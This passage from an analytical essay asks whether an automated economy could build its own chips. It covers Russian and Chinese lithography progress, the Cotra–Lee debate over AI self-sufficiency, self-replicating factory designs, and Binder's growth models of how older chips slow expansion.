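The programme may also be shrinking. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia Has Officially Admitted the Failure of Its “Electronic Sovereignty” Initiative* (2026) claims that Russia has cancelled some of the equipment projects and that funding for chipmaking tools will fall $423 million short between 2026 and 2028. The agency has an interest in publicising Russian failures, but its claim is consistent with Russia's repeated lowering of its targets. An earlier plan called for 28 nm chips in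 2027, and the later one aimed for 65 nm scanners by 2030.

Russia's slow progress is weak evidence about how long a large effort would take, because the project was small. CNews's breakdown of the latest stage of the 130 nm project includes only 95 million roubles for wages, a little over $1 million. Planar and Lassard also paid their own people, but the whole team was probably a few hundred at most. An economy with a million AI engineers could work on every tool and every chemical at once. Russia's experience does show that after building a prototype scanner, most of the tools and chemicals on the list still have to be developed.

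### China's dry and immersion scanners

China has put far more people and money into the problem and has got much further. Its firms AMEC, Naura and ACM Research already mass-produce tools that etch, clean and heat wafers and deposit films on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. China lags in lithography.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is China's oldest scanner maker. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough* lists the capabilities of its established series as 90, 110 and 280 nm. According to SMEE's catalogue, these numbers are resolutions, meaning the finest half-pitch each machine can print, rather than node names. A scanner that actually resolves 90 nm could in theory print the wiring of a 65 nm-node chip, provided it also aligns the layers accurately enough.

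It is hard to check how well these machines work in production. SMEE says in *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, that its dry scanners have helped make more than 10 million wafers and are available over 92 percent of the time. These figures cover only scanners that use 365 nm and 248 nm light, the kinds needed for 180 nm chips. If the claims are roughly true, China can already make the lithography machines for a 180 nm fab by itself, which is probably the best evidence that a closed economy could do so.

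SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion scanner in December 2023, but Tom's Hardware later found no sign that any chipmaker had adopted it for mass production. In September 2025, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng. Van Gerven (2025) noted in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* that some of the scanner's parts came from abroad.

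In July 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, named the state-owned firm Aishengna as the first to produce Chinese immersion scanners in series. The firm dates from August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters expected the first deliveries later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already gone to customers for testing.

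Even a small number of immersion scanners could supply a fab, if they work. Suppose a 28 nm process uses immersion lithography for 12 of its mask layers and simpler lithography for the rest, and a scanner exposes 100 wafers an hour for 80 percent of the time. Each scanner then supports almost 4,900 wafers a month, so a fab making 40,000 wafers a month needs nine. Aishengna's planned output for 2026 and 2027 would be enough for two such fabs, with a few scanners left over.

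But nobody outside these companies knows whether the scanners are that good. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that mass production depends on accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of new machines can't yet demonstrate. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Information, adds that some critical parts still come from Japan and that late deliveries by Chinese suppliers are limiting output. It also cites a June forecast by the AI Futures Project that Chinese immersion scanners would not be used commercially until the mid-2030s. That forecast predates the news about Aishengna and may now be too pessimistic for 28 nm, the least demanding use of such a machine.

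China took more than 20 years to get from the founding of SMEE to a first batch of immersion scanners. For most of that time, its chipmakers had little reason to buy domestic machines. SMIC, for example, introduced its 28 nm process in 2015 with ASML scanners. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, date the American restrictions on the whole Chinese chip industry to 2022, only four years before Aishengna's machines appeared. A large, determined effort with thousands of experienced engineers would therefore probably need closer to ten years than twenty. China still imports at least a few parts and most of the immersion photoresist.

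### The know-how that nobody has written down

Chinese engineers could study working foreign equipment and learn from colleagues who had run it for years, but machines on their own would have no experienced people to learn from. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much this matters, among other points. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

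The debate grew out of a January 2026 post in which Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep the AI systems making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition allows any kind of chip, so an economy using mature-node chips would meet it if it could keep growing, and might do so earlier than one that also had to rebuild EUV scanners.

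Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent. Much of the gap comes from their views on robots. Lee considers the hands of present humanoids far too clumsy and their bodies too fragile and expensive to repair. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good prototype and the hundreds of millions of robots required. Cotra suspects the robots' main weakness is their software.

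In Lee's thought experiment about know-how, everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific about some machine, such as the settings that prevent a particular fault, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book.

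Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this know-how before anyone vanishes, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure about the profit. He supposed that fabs have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines. Replacing those people, he thought, would save wages without making the fab much faster. The moderator, Clara Collier, answered that a shortage of trained people limits how quickly companies can build new fabs, and Lee agreed that being able to build more would be profitable.

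The profit motive seems strong for TSMC's newest plants and much weaker for a mature-node economy. A 180 nm fab earns far less per wafer, and some of the people who know its tools best have retired. Collier raised a similar worry about suppliers further up the chain, where there may be less reason to train an AI on each narrow job. A company that polishes lenses or mixes photoresist also has good reason to keep its methods away from anyone else's AI. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over such jobs, much as language models learned many mental tasks at once. So for many of the listed tools and materials, her case depends on AI that can learn by trial and error.

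Trial and error in a fab is slow however fast the AI thinks, because a wafer usually spends a day to a day and a half on each mask layer, much of it waiting in a queue. A 28 nm wafer with 45 layers takes about eight weeks, and a 180 nm wafer with 25 layers takes about a month. If engineers needed 30 complete rounds, which is a guess, and each built on the one before, they would take four to five years at 28 nm and two and a half at 180 nm. Fabs can rush test wafers through in less than half the usual time, try many settings side by side, and test a few steps without finishing the wafer, so a well-organised effort might be several times faster. Engineers would also need to go through this trial and error in the plants that make the resist, lenses and lasers, though much of this could happen in parallel.

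Engineers took about 40 years to get from the first integrated circuits, in 1958 and 1959, to the 180 nm process in 1999, which gives a rough upper limit on how long a rebuild would take. They had no textbook for what came next and no finished tools to copy. Anyone who starts with the books, the machines and samples of every chip should need much less time, so "decades" looks too long for a restart at 180 nm. It is more believable for 28 nm, especially if some of the tools break before anyone understands them. But East Germany had samples, foreign documents and its own optics company, and it still couldn't make its memory chips cheaply.

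Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than most situations that someone trying to control a machine economy would face. Cotra suggests weaker milestones, in which AI directs a limited number of people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than thousands. A government that ran a machine economy would have its own chip engineers, so it would face Lee's problem only if they all left or refused to help.

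## Consider importing chips or using simpler electronics

A chip plant is so hard to reproduce that most designers of self-reproducing machines have tried to avoid needing one. Some would import the chips and make everything else. Others would replace chips with something a crude workshop can make, such as vacuum tubes or clockwork. Nearly all the designs are for the Moon or the asteroids, where shipping from Earth is expensive, so their designers worry about the weight of imports. On Earth freight is cheap, and the danger is that a supplier refuses to sell.

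With enough imports, self-reproduction becomes trivial. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Real designs differ mainly in how much they import ready-made.

### Making chips from the start

In a 1980 summer study reported in a NASA book, a team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would build a copy of itself in about a year using lunar soil and sunlight. In the version that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, robots dig up soil and a chemical sector separates it into useful materials. A fabrication sector turns these into parts, tools and electronic components, and an assembly sector puts the parts together. The study team allowed 7 tonnes and about 20 kW for the chipmaking equipment, a figure it got from a private communication.

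That estimate looks much too low. A single modern immersion scanner weighs more than 7 tonnes. Chips in 1980 had features of about three micrometres, which simpler machines could print, but a plant still needed furnaces, implanters, etchers, very clean air and very pure water. To make its first copy, the lunar factory would also have to reproduce all this equipment, including the lenses.

The team's procedure for finding such gaps was to list the parts that the factory can't make, add machines to make them, and then check what the new machines need. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the three checks involved: whether the system can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. For most metal parts, the list of missing parts soon stops growing, because a machine shop can make most of another machine shop.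 For a chip line, the list keeps growing, because even the instruments that check the scanner's lenses need parts of their own.

Freitas and Merkle report that earlier studies of manufacturing in space reached 90 to 96 percent closure. They quote the engineer Friedman, who pointed out that making a few ounces of chips takes many tonnes of equipment, so chips come first on everyone's list of imports. They put the ratio at about 35,000 to one.

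This ratio is a good reason to leave chipmaking out of a 100-tonne seed, but it matters much less to a large economy. A humanoid's chips contain very roughly 8,000 square millimetres of silicon. If a fab loses a third of each 300 mm wafer to defects and edges, one wafer supplies about six robots. A fab producing 40,000 wafers a month then supplies nearly 3 million robots a year. At 60 kg each, those robots weigh about 170,000 tonnes, far more than the fab's tools. The difficulty for an economy of that size is the number of different things it must learn to make.

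*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes another option the NASA team considered, in which workers on Earth control the factory directly and the computer on the Moon only manages the connection. The factory would need a much simpler computer, but production would stop whenever the workers stopped.

### Importing chips

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues plan to import electronics at first and make them later. They would start with 7.7 tonnes of machines on the Moon, including about 390 kg (5 percent) of electronics. These machines would build a cruder second generation around electronics boxes from Earth. The third generation would make its own circuit boards but still import the chips. The fourth would build lithography machines, the fifth would make chips, and the sixth would make everything.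 In total, they would land 12 to 41 tonnes over about 20 years, depending on how fast the industry grows.

A growing lunar industry cannot keep importing its electronics, because the launch bill would grow with it. In the fast version, the Moon ends up with 40,000 tonnes of machines. If 5 percent of that were imported electronics, 2,000 tonnes would have to be landed. The paper puts the price of reaching low orbit at about $10,000 per kilogram, and landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching about four. Launching the electronics would therefore cost $80 billion. If the industry then tripled every year, the launch bill would pass $2 trillion three years later. Metzger and colleagues expect importing chips alone to become unaffordable within a few decades.

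Metzger and colleagues' plan for making chips is much weaker than their case for needing them. They use a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time, and they simply assume that lithography machines will appear in the fourth generation. With two-year generations, the robots would go from importing chips to making their own in about four years. China took more than 20 years to get from its first scanner company to a small batch of immersion scanners. The lunar chips could be far cruder, and Metzger's team would accept slower growth if the electronics came late, but four years is still very optimistic.

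*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a partially self-replicating design that brings electronics and solar cells from Earth instead of making them. Its self-replication would improve as technology allows.

In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, Jensen (2023), a retired engineer from the avionics firm Rockwell Collins, estimates how far a fixed supply of imports could go. He would send 8.6 tonnes to an asteroid, including four six-limbed "spider" robots and control units for 3,000 more. The spiders make their own frames from asteroid rock and build about 23,500 simpler clockwork machines. Imports make up 1 to 5 percent of the whole, and once they run out, the spiders can't build any more machines. In Jensen's simulation, this is enough to build the frame of a space station almost 5 km across in 12 years.

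The supply list appears to have at least one gap. It includes 6,000 solar cells, enough for only 750 spiders at the eight cells per spider the paper specifies elsewhere.

The engineer Carl Feynman proposed a version for Earth in 2024. His Autofac is a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and small machine tools. It gets its AI by Wi-Fi from a data centre. By weight, its inputs are 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including the electronics. Feynman puts the non-steel parts in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram.

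Feynman estimates that an Autofac could copy itself in five weeks. A machinist needs about a year to build a machine shop's worth of tools. Tools at one-fifth scale take a fifth as long to make, and working around the clock makes the job four times faster. He then doubles the result because robots are clumsy. At that rate there would be about a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. Someone would have to supply a billion starter packs, about half of them in the last five weeks. By then, the capacity of the factories that make the packs would limit growth.

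### What the imports weigh

Imported chips weigh less if they arrive as bare silicon instead of in packages. In a 60 kg humanoid robot with 1,500 chips, the packaged chips weigh around 120 grams in total, or 0.2 percent of the robot's weight. Most are small parts that weigh about 0.05 to 0.1 grams each, and the AI computer and its memory add perhaps 30 grams. The silicon inside the packages weighs about 6 grams.

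| What arrives ready-made | Per robot | Share of the robot's weight | For a million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 6 g | 0.01% | 6 tonnes |
| Packaged chips | 120 g | 0.2% | 120 tonnes |
| Jensen's control units | 0.7 kg | 0.8% of 85 kg | 700 tonnes |
| Electronics in Metzger and colleagues' robots | 15 kg | 10% of 150 kg | 15,000 tonnes |

The first two rows are rough estimates. One Boeing 747 freighter could carry the packaged chips for a million robots, while the robots themselves would weigh 60,000 tonnes.

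Importing bare silicon saves weight but requires a packaging plant, and importing packaged chips requires a factory for circuit boards. Both facilities are much easier to build than a fab. On Earth, an economy would probably import finished boards while it could and learn to make them before the supply became uncertain.

### How long a stockpile lasts

Suppose an economy has a million robots and a stock of chips for a billion more. If nothing breaks, the number of doublings the stock can support is

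log₂(1 + stock ÷ starting population) = log₂(1,001) ≈ 10.

The last doubling uses about half the stock of chips, because it adds as many robots as already exist. A stock for two billion robots would therefore allow only one more doubling than a stock for one billion. Ten more doublings would require a stock for about a trillion robots.

Breakdowns only slightly reduce the number of doublings that a stock of chips can support. Suppose 9 percent of robots need a full new set of chips each year, the pessimistic rate used earlier for AI accelerators. If the economy doubles every year, the stock lasts for 9.8 doublings, or about ten years. If it doubles every five years, more chips go to repairs, but the stock still lasts for 9.2 doublings, or 46 years. Once the stock ran out, the robot population would halve about every seven years unless the robots could salvage chips from one another.

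A stockpile is therefore far more useful to a slow economy than to a fast one. It can also give a fast economy ten years to build a fab, which may be the stockpile's most valuable use.

Stockpiling enough chips for a billion robots would be hard to hide. At 1,500 chips each, the robots would need 1.5 trillion chips, and the world makes only a little over a trillion a year, even counting single power transistors.

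The economy could also run more machines per imported chip. Jensen's 3,000 spiders each tend about eight clockwork machines, so the same number of control units supports about nine times as many machines. This allows about three extra doublings, but only once.

### Clockwork and vacuum tubes

Jensen uses clockwork because workers can make gears, cams and springs from impure metal or ceramic, with errors of up to a millimetre. A cam is a shaped disc that pushes a lever as it turns, so its outline acts as a program. Automatic lathes controlled by cams made screws by the million for most of the twentieth century, but making a different part required changing the cams.

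Such a machine can be very fast at a fixed task. Jensen's truss builder makes a metre of truss in 0.15 hours, 40 times faster than a spider. But it takes about 11,000 hours of spider labour to build, more than a fifth of it for 11 clockwork units. The spiders also have to load the machines, wind their springs and adjust their settings. In the simulations, growth stops being useful when every spider is busy tending existing machines. Clockwork reduces the number of computers an economy needs, but the economy still needs a way to detect jams.

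Vacuum tubes are more flexible. A hot wire or plate gives off electrons, which cross a vacuum to a second plate. A small voltage on a grid between them controls the flow, so a tube can switch or amplify a signal, as a transistor does. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes two robots that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in 1948 and 1949 with just two tubes each. They explored, avoided obstacles, and moved towards or away from light.

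*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes work at Carleton University in Canada towards a self-replicating machine for the Moon. Ellery has argued for controlling it with vacuum tubes instead of chips. Tubes are made mainly of metals such as tungsten and nickel, plus glass or ceramic, and a workshop can make them without a clean room or nanometre precision. The Moon has some of these materials, asteroid fragments could supply others, and the Moon's surface already provides the vacuum. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests generating electricity in a similar way, with concentrated sunlight heating a surface so that it emits electrons. This would replace solar cells, which, like chips, need purified semiconductors.

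Computing with tubes takes a lot of space and power. ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tonnes, drew 150 kW and did 5,000 additions a second. Correcting the current in a single robot motor digitally takes about 10 million operations a second, which would require about 2,000 ENIACs.

Ellery would avoid this by wiring neural networks directly from analogue parts instead of building a general-purpose computer. An analogue circuit can control a motor without step-by-step arithmetic. The K2-W, a tube amplifier sold from 1953, used two glass tubes and drew roughly 6 watts. If each motor needs a dozen such amplifiers, which is a guess, a humanoid with 43 motors needs about 1,000 tubes and 3 kW, while the rest of the robot may draw only 200 watts. ENIAC eventually lost about one tube every two days. At the same rate per tube, the humanoid would lose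 one about every five weeks, and probably more often because walking would shake the tubes.

Analogue wiring doesn't make the larger networks practical. The simplest circuit uses one resistor per weight. The vision-language-action model π0 has 3.3 billion weights, including its word lookup table, so at a tenth of a gram each, the resistors alone would weigh 330 tonnes. Tubes could run fixed machines connected to the grid, but not a robot that has to find out why a pump has stopped.

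### Chips from the 1980s

One reader of Feynman's proposal suggested using chips like those of the 1980s for each Autofac's onboard electronics. This is a much better compromise. In 1986, Texas Instruments sold a signal processor that executed 10 million instructions a second, enough to control one motor.

| Control | Speed | Size | Power | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork and cams | A few fixed steps a second | Often kilograms | A spring or turning shaft | Parts wear; needs winding and adjusting |
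| ENIAC, 1945 | 5,000 additions a second | 27 tonnes | 150 kW | One tube failure every two days |
| Signal processor, 1986 | 10 million instructions a second | One small chip | About 0.5 W | Usually over ten years |
| 180 nm chip the size of Google's first TPU | 350 billion operations a second | One large chip | About 4 W | Usually over ten years |

The larger AI models are still out of reach. By the textbook scaling rule, a chip the size of the first TPU would do about 2 billion operations a second if it were made on a one-micrometre process, typical of the late 1980s. One run of π0 on that chip would take more than half an hour. Running it every 0.8 seconds would require about 2,500 chips and 2.6 kW for each robot. Even if every chip worked, they would fill nearly fifty 150 mm wafers.

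An economy could combine the two approaches by making 1980s chips for its motors and importing accelerators for its data centres. One NVIDIA Rubin at a quarter of its peak speed could run π0 twice a second for about 500 robots. The economy would then import two accelerators per thousand robots instead of more than a million chips. It would still have to make the robots' cameras and radio links, but both existed in the 1980s.

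Making even these chips needs more than a well-equipped workshop. The same reader pointed out that 1980s semiconductors require about two dozen unusual, extremely pure chemicals, so the Autofacs would first have to build a complex chemical industry. NASA's team listed only five high-purity elements for its electronics: silicon, oxygen, aluminium, phosphorus and boron. But that list mostly covers what stays in the chip, and a plant also uses up etching gases, photoresist and cleaning acids.

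### What anyone has built

None of these complete systems exists. Metzger and colleagues modeled theirs in a spreadsheet, and Jensen ran simulations with only rough designs for most of the machines. Feynman's five weeks is an estimate, although he checked the starting figure of one year with a professional machinist. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that mathematicians have proved self-replicating machines are possible, but that building one has turned out to be harder.

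Some of the required technology exists. Ellery reports progress in 3D printing electric motors from basic materials. Printing motors this way would close an important gap, since a robot has dozens of them. Automated machining has also advanced considerably. A reader of Feynman's proposal had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machine shop. Machines there commonly ran for more than six hours without human help, but some still needed frequent attention.

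The closest thing to a working example is at FANUC in Japan. Freitas and Merkle report that its first "unmanned" robot factory opened in 1981, lost money and eventually shut. In a plant that opened in 1998, robots assemble robots of the same kind from parts that others supply. *Embodied artificial evolution*, a 2012 review, similarly reports that robots could copy structures made of ready-made modules, but that nobody had found a way for them to reproduce modules that contained motors, gears or chips.

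## Estimate how much older chips slow growth

An economy that makes its own chips has to take machines away from other work, and making older chips requires more machines for the same amount of computing. How much this slows growth depends on how much of the economy's total effort went into making chips to begin with.

### An economy of machines and chips

A simple model of the economy has only two products, machine bodies and chip sets. A working machine needs one of each. In a year, one machine can make either one body or 20 chip sets (these numbers are invented).

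An economy of 100 machines grows fastest when about five of them make chips, because bodies and chip sets then arrive at the same rate. If 20 make chips, they produce 400 chip sets a year, but the other 80 produce only 80 bodies, so the economy gains 80 machines and leaves 320 chip sets unused. If only two make chips, the others produce 98 bodies, but there are only 40 chip sets, so the economy gains 40 machines. At the best split, a finished machine takes 1.05 machine-years of work, and the stock grows at 1 ÷ 1.05 = 0.95 a year.

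This maximum is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it for any number of products. An economy that grows continuously at a rate g doubles in 0.69 ÷ g years, so this one doubles in about nine months.

If chip sets take ten times as much work, a finished machine takes 1.5 machine-years and the doubling time rises to just over a year. If they take a hundred times as much, a finished machine takes six machine-years and the doubling time is more than four years. The first tenfold increase slows growth only a little because chips start at 5 percent of the work, but the second slows it a lot because chips are by then a third of the work.

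### Binder's calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. He combines the government's 2017 tables of purchases between industries with figures for the value of each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Such tables have a fairly good forecasting record. Binder notes that their inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

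Binder then replaces every worker with machines. Physical work needs a robot body, which costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs day and night. All work needs computing in a data centre. He assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, trades with nobody, and uses today's production methods without improvement.

| How hard plants run | Labour free | Central costs | Robots and computing cost 10 times as much |
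|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

The table gives growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets. Binder's central rate, 0.788 a year before rounding, assumes plants run day and night. The doubling time of just over two years assumes both tenfold costs and today's working hours, so higher costs account for only part of the slowdown.

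The result doesn't depend much on American data. With free labour and coarser tables, Binder gets 0.54 a year for the United States and the same average for the other rich countries he tested.

The tables are less reliable for chips. The government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each detailed industry the average for its broad industry. Chipmaking therefore gets the average for electronics, which includes assembly plants that are much simpler and cheaper than a fab. This is one reason a chip bottleneck might not show up in his tables.

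### What happens when computing costs more

In Binder's central case, a $425,000 server replaces 130 workers who would each earn $70,000 a year. That is about 5 cents of data-centre capital for each dollar of yearly labour replaced. At ten times the capital cost, it would be about 50 cents, and at a hundred times, about $5.

His published results stop at ten times, but a simplified version of the model can go further. If labour accounts for about 60 cents of each dollar of output, the central case needs 3 cents of data-centre capital (C) per dollar of yearly output. The growth rate is then roughly

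growth rate = (1 − 0.35 × C) ÷ (1.23 + C)

The 1.23 stands for all other capital, including robots, and is set so that the formula gives Binder's central rate. The 0.35 is the yearly cost of running and replacing the servers as a share of their purchase price. Running costs are about 15 percent in Binder's figures, and the formula assumes that another 20 percent of the servers need replacing each year. As a check, if robot bodies also become ten times as expensive, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.45, compared with 0.46 in Binder's full calculation.

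| Cost of computing compared with Binder's | Data-centre capital per dollar of yearly labour | Doubling time | Doubling time if yearly upkeep is only 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.05 | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | $0.50 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 14 times | $0.70 | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 40 times | $2 | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | $5 | No growth | 4.2 years |

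Computing stops being a minor cost somewhere between 20 and 40 times Binder's figure. The economy takes twice as long to double as in the central case at about 23 times that figure, or at about 35 times if the servers are cheap to maintain. At a hundred times the figure, upkeep alone costs $1.75 a year for each dollar of labour that the servers replace, so the economy would shrink. The servers' lifespan has little effect at ten times the figure, but at a hundred times it determines whether the economy can grow at all.

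At 28 nm, chips would most likely cost 10 to 15 times as much as current accelerators, as estimated earlier, and growth would therefore slow moderately, with the doubling time rising from just under 11 months to between 14 and 17. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder, so the owners' spending could easily matter more than the choice of process. At 180 nm, chips would cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as current accelerators, and an economy that used only these chips for computing probably couldn't grow at all.

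Binder reaches a similar conclusion in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he calculates how long each sector takes to supply all of its own output that goes into building a copy of itself. For computing, that output is the AI labour used to make and install new servers, which existing servers supply in about ten days. If the cost rises a hundredfold, this takes nearly three years, and the economy can't double in less than about two years, even if nothing else limits it.

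These estimates assume Carlsmith's central figure for the computing needed to match a brain, but his range runs from a hundredth of that figure to a hundred times it. Any change in that figure multiplies the added cost of older chips. If a tenth of his central figure is enough, 28 nm chips at 14 times the cost make computing only 1.4 times as expensive as in Binder's central case, and the effect on growth would be barely noticeable. If ten times his figure is needed, computing costs 140 times as much, and the older chips stop growth.

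### The extra electricity

Binder's servers draw about 92 watts for each worker they replace. The 28 nm chips for one worker draw about 190 watts, and doubling that to allow for memory, networks and cooling gives 380. American power plants generate about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2,900 watts for each person at work. Computing on 28 nm chips would add about 13 percent to that figure, compared with 3 percent for Binder's servers.

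With 28 nm chips, the power supply costs much less to build than the data centres. Solar panels with a few hours of battery storage cost very roughly $6 per watt of average output, so the 380 watts each worker needs would cost about $2,300, or 3 cents per dollar of yearly labour. Servers at 14 times Binder's cost come to 70 cents. But chips made at 180 nm use about 26 times as much energy per operation, so each worker would need nearly 10 kilowatts, more than three times present American generation per worker, and about $60,000 of solar plant.

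Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth slightly more than using 28 nm chips at 14 times the cost, which cuts the growth rate to about 0.52 a year. Binder calculates that his economy's rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 if it switches from fossil fuels to solar panels with four hours of storage, and to 0.50 if it switches to nuclear power. By the simplified formula, an economy with both solar power and 28 nm chips would double in about two years.

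Binder expects solar equipment to get much easier to build. In the fourth part of the series, he designs a solar grid for fast reproduction, with thin plastic-backed panels that need to last only a year, and finds that it could double every few weeks. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet produces at scale. If something like it works, powering older chips would be a very small problem.

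### What a slow fab costs

A fab takes two to three years to build, which is expensive in a fast-growing economy because the money invested earns nothing until the fab is finished. Over L years, the same money invested in machines that start work at once would grow by a factor of e^(gL), where g is the growth rate, so the fab effectively costs e^(gL) times its price.

Binder reasons that if builders spend money evenly during construction, the average dollar is spent about half the construction time before the fab is finished. For a fab that takes two to three years to build, this is 1 to 1.5 years.

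| Average wait | Cost factor at a growth rate of 0.788 | Cost factor at a growth rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (two-year build, even spending) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 years (three-year build, even spending) | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 years (two-year build, all paid at the start) | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 years (three-year build, all paid at the start) | 10.6 | 4.5 |

The factor of ten applies only to the fab, which is a small part of the cost of a worker's computing. A $6 billion fab that makes 40,000 wafers of 28 nm chips a month equips almost 29 million workers a year, if each wafer supplies the processors for about 60 workers, Carlsmith's central estimate. That is about $210 of fab per worker. The factor of 3.3 raises this to roughly $690, or 1 cent per dollar of yearly labour, and the factor of 10.6 raises it to about 3 cents per dollar.

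This figure is so far below the 70 cents in the earlier table that the multiplier of 14 may be too pessimistic. The multiplier scales up the price of a current server, and much of that price is NVIDIA's profit. Packages, memory, circuit boards and buildings account for more of the gap, but those have to be made too. At the top of Carlsmith's range, each worker would need a hundred times as many chips. The fab would then cost about $1 per dollar of yearly labour, and the 1.5-year wait would be a serious problem.

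The delay does more damage when the builders misjudge demand. If an economy doubles every year and its new fabs open a year late, it has half the chips it planned for. A manufacturer that orders too few standard machines can usually correct the mistake within months, but a fab's owners need years.

Other buildings also take time to construct. When Binder adds an average delay of one year for every structure in the economy, the central growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.60 a year. His combined case has delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and it doubles the cost of mining, partly to account for replacing fossil fuels. The economy then grows at 0.59 a year and doubles in 1.2 years. If that case also includes 28 nm chips at 14 times the cost, the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years.

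These rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. A real economy would start with too many restaurants and too few machine-tool plants. Binder estimates that today's economy would need several years for its first doubling, and that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. A mature-node economy also has to build up accelerator production in that period, because existing 28 nm fabs are already making other products.

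### Who expects fast growth and who doesn't

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar derive their one-year doubling time in two ways. American factories produce about half the value of their equipment and buildings each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running the factories around the clock and managing them better would cut this to about one year.

The other method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the cost of building the robot's factory can be spread over perhaps ten years of production. If everything has to double within a year, each robot's price has to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Allowing for this and for cheaper AI management, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year, though they trust this method less.

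Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Neither of their calculations treats chips separately. They also expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. In their table, the cost of a typical product halves after output has doubled about three times, while computing improved about 15 times faster. Much of the improvement in computing came from smaller transistors, which a mature-node economy would not have.

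By contrast, an engineer who develops AI for one of Samsung's American chip plants expects chip output to grow by only 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year over the next two or three years, even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots. Without such AI and robots, the engineer expects 7 percent. Output would take eight years or more to double at the faster rate. For chips below 7 nm, the engineer forecasts growth of 16.8 to 18.2 percent with the AI and robots and 14 percent without them.

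The argument is that fabs already run almost without people except for repairs, so robots have little left to speed up. The remaining delays come from waiting for equipment, test wafers and physical processes that can't go faster. Several of these delays apply only to leading-edge chips.

| Constraint | Specific to EUV or the leading edge? | At 28 to 180 nm |
|---|---|---|
| ASML can build only so many EUV machines, and customers wait 12 to 18 months | Yes | Disappears, though few firms make immersion scanners for 28 nm |
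| Nobody can fully simulate the quantum effects in 3 nm chips | Yes | Much less important |
| An idle $300 million machine is so expensive that owners won't trust new robots near it | Mostly | Older tools are cheaper, so mistakes cost less |
| Engineers need one to two years of test wafers to make a new process reliable | Partly | Shorter for a copy of a working process |
| A wafer takes months to finish | No | One to two months |
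| New tools must run for weeks or months to reveal slow faults | No | The same |
| Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength | No | The same |

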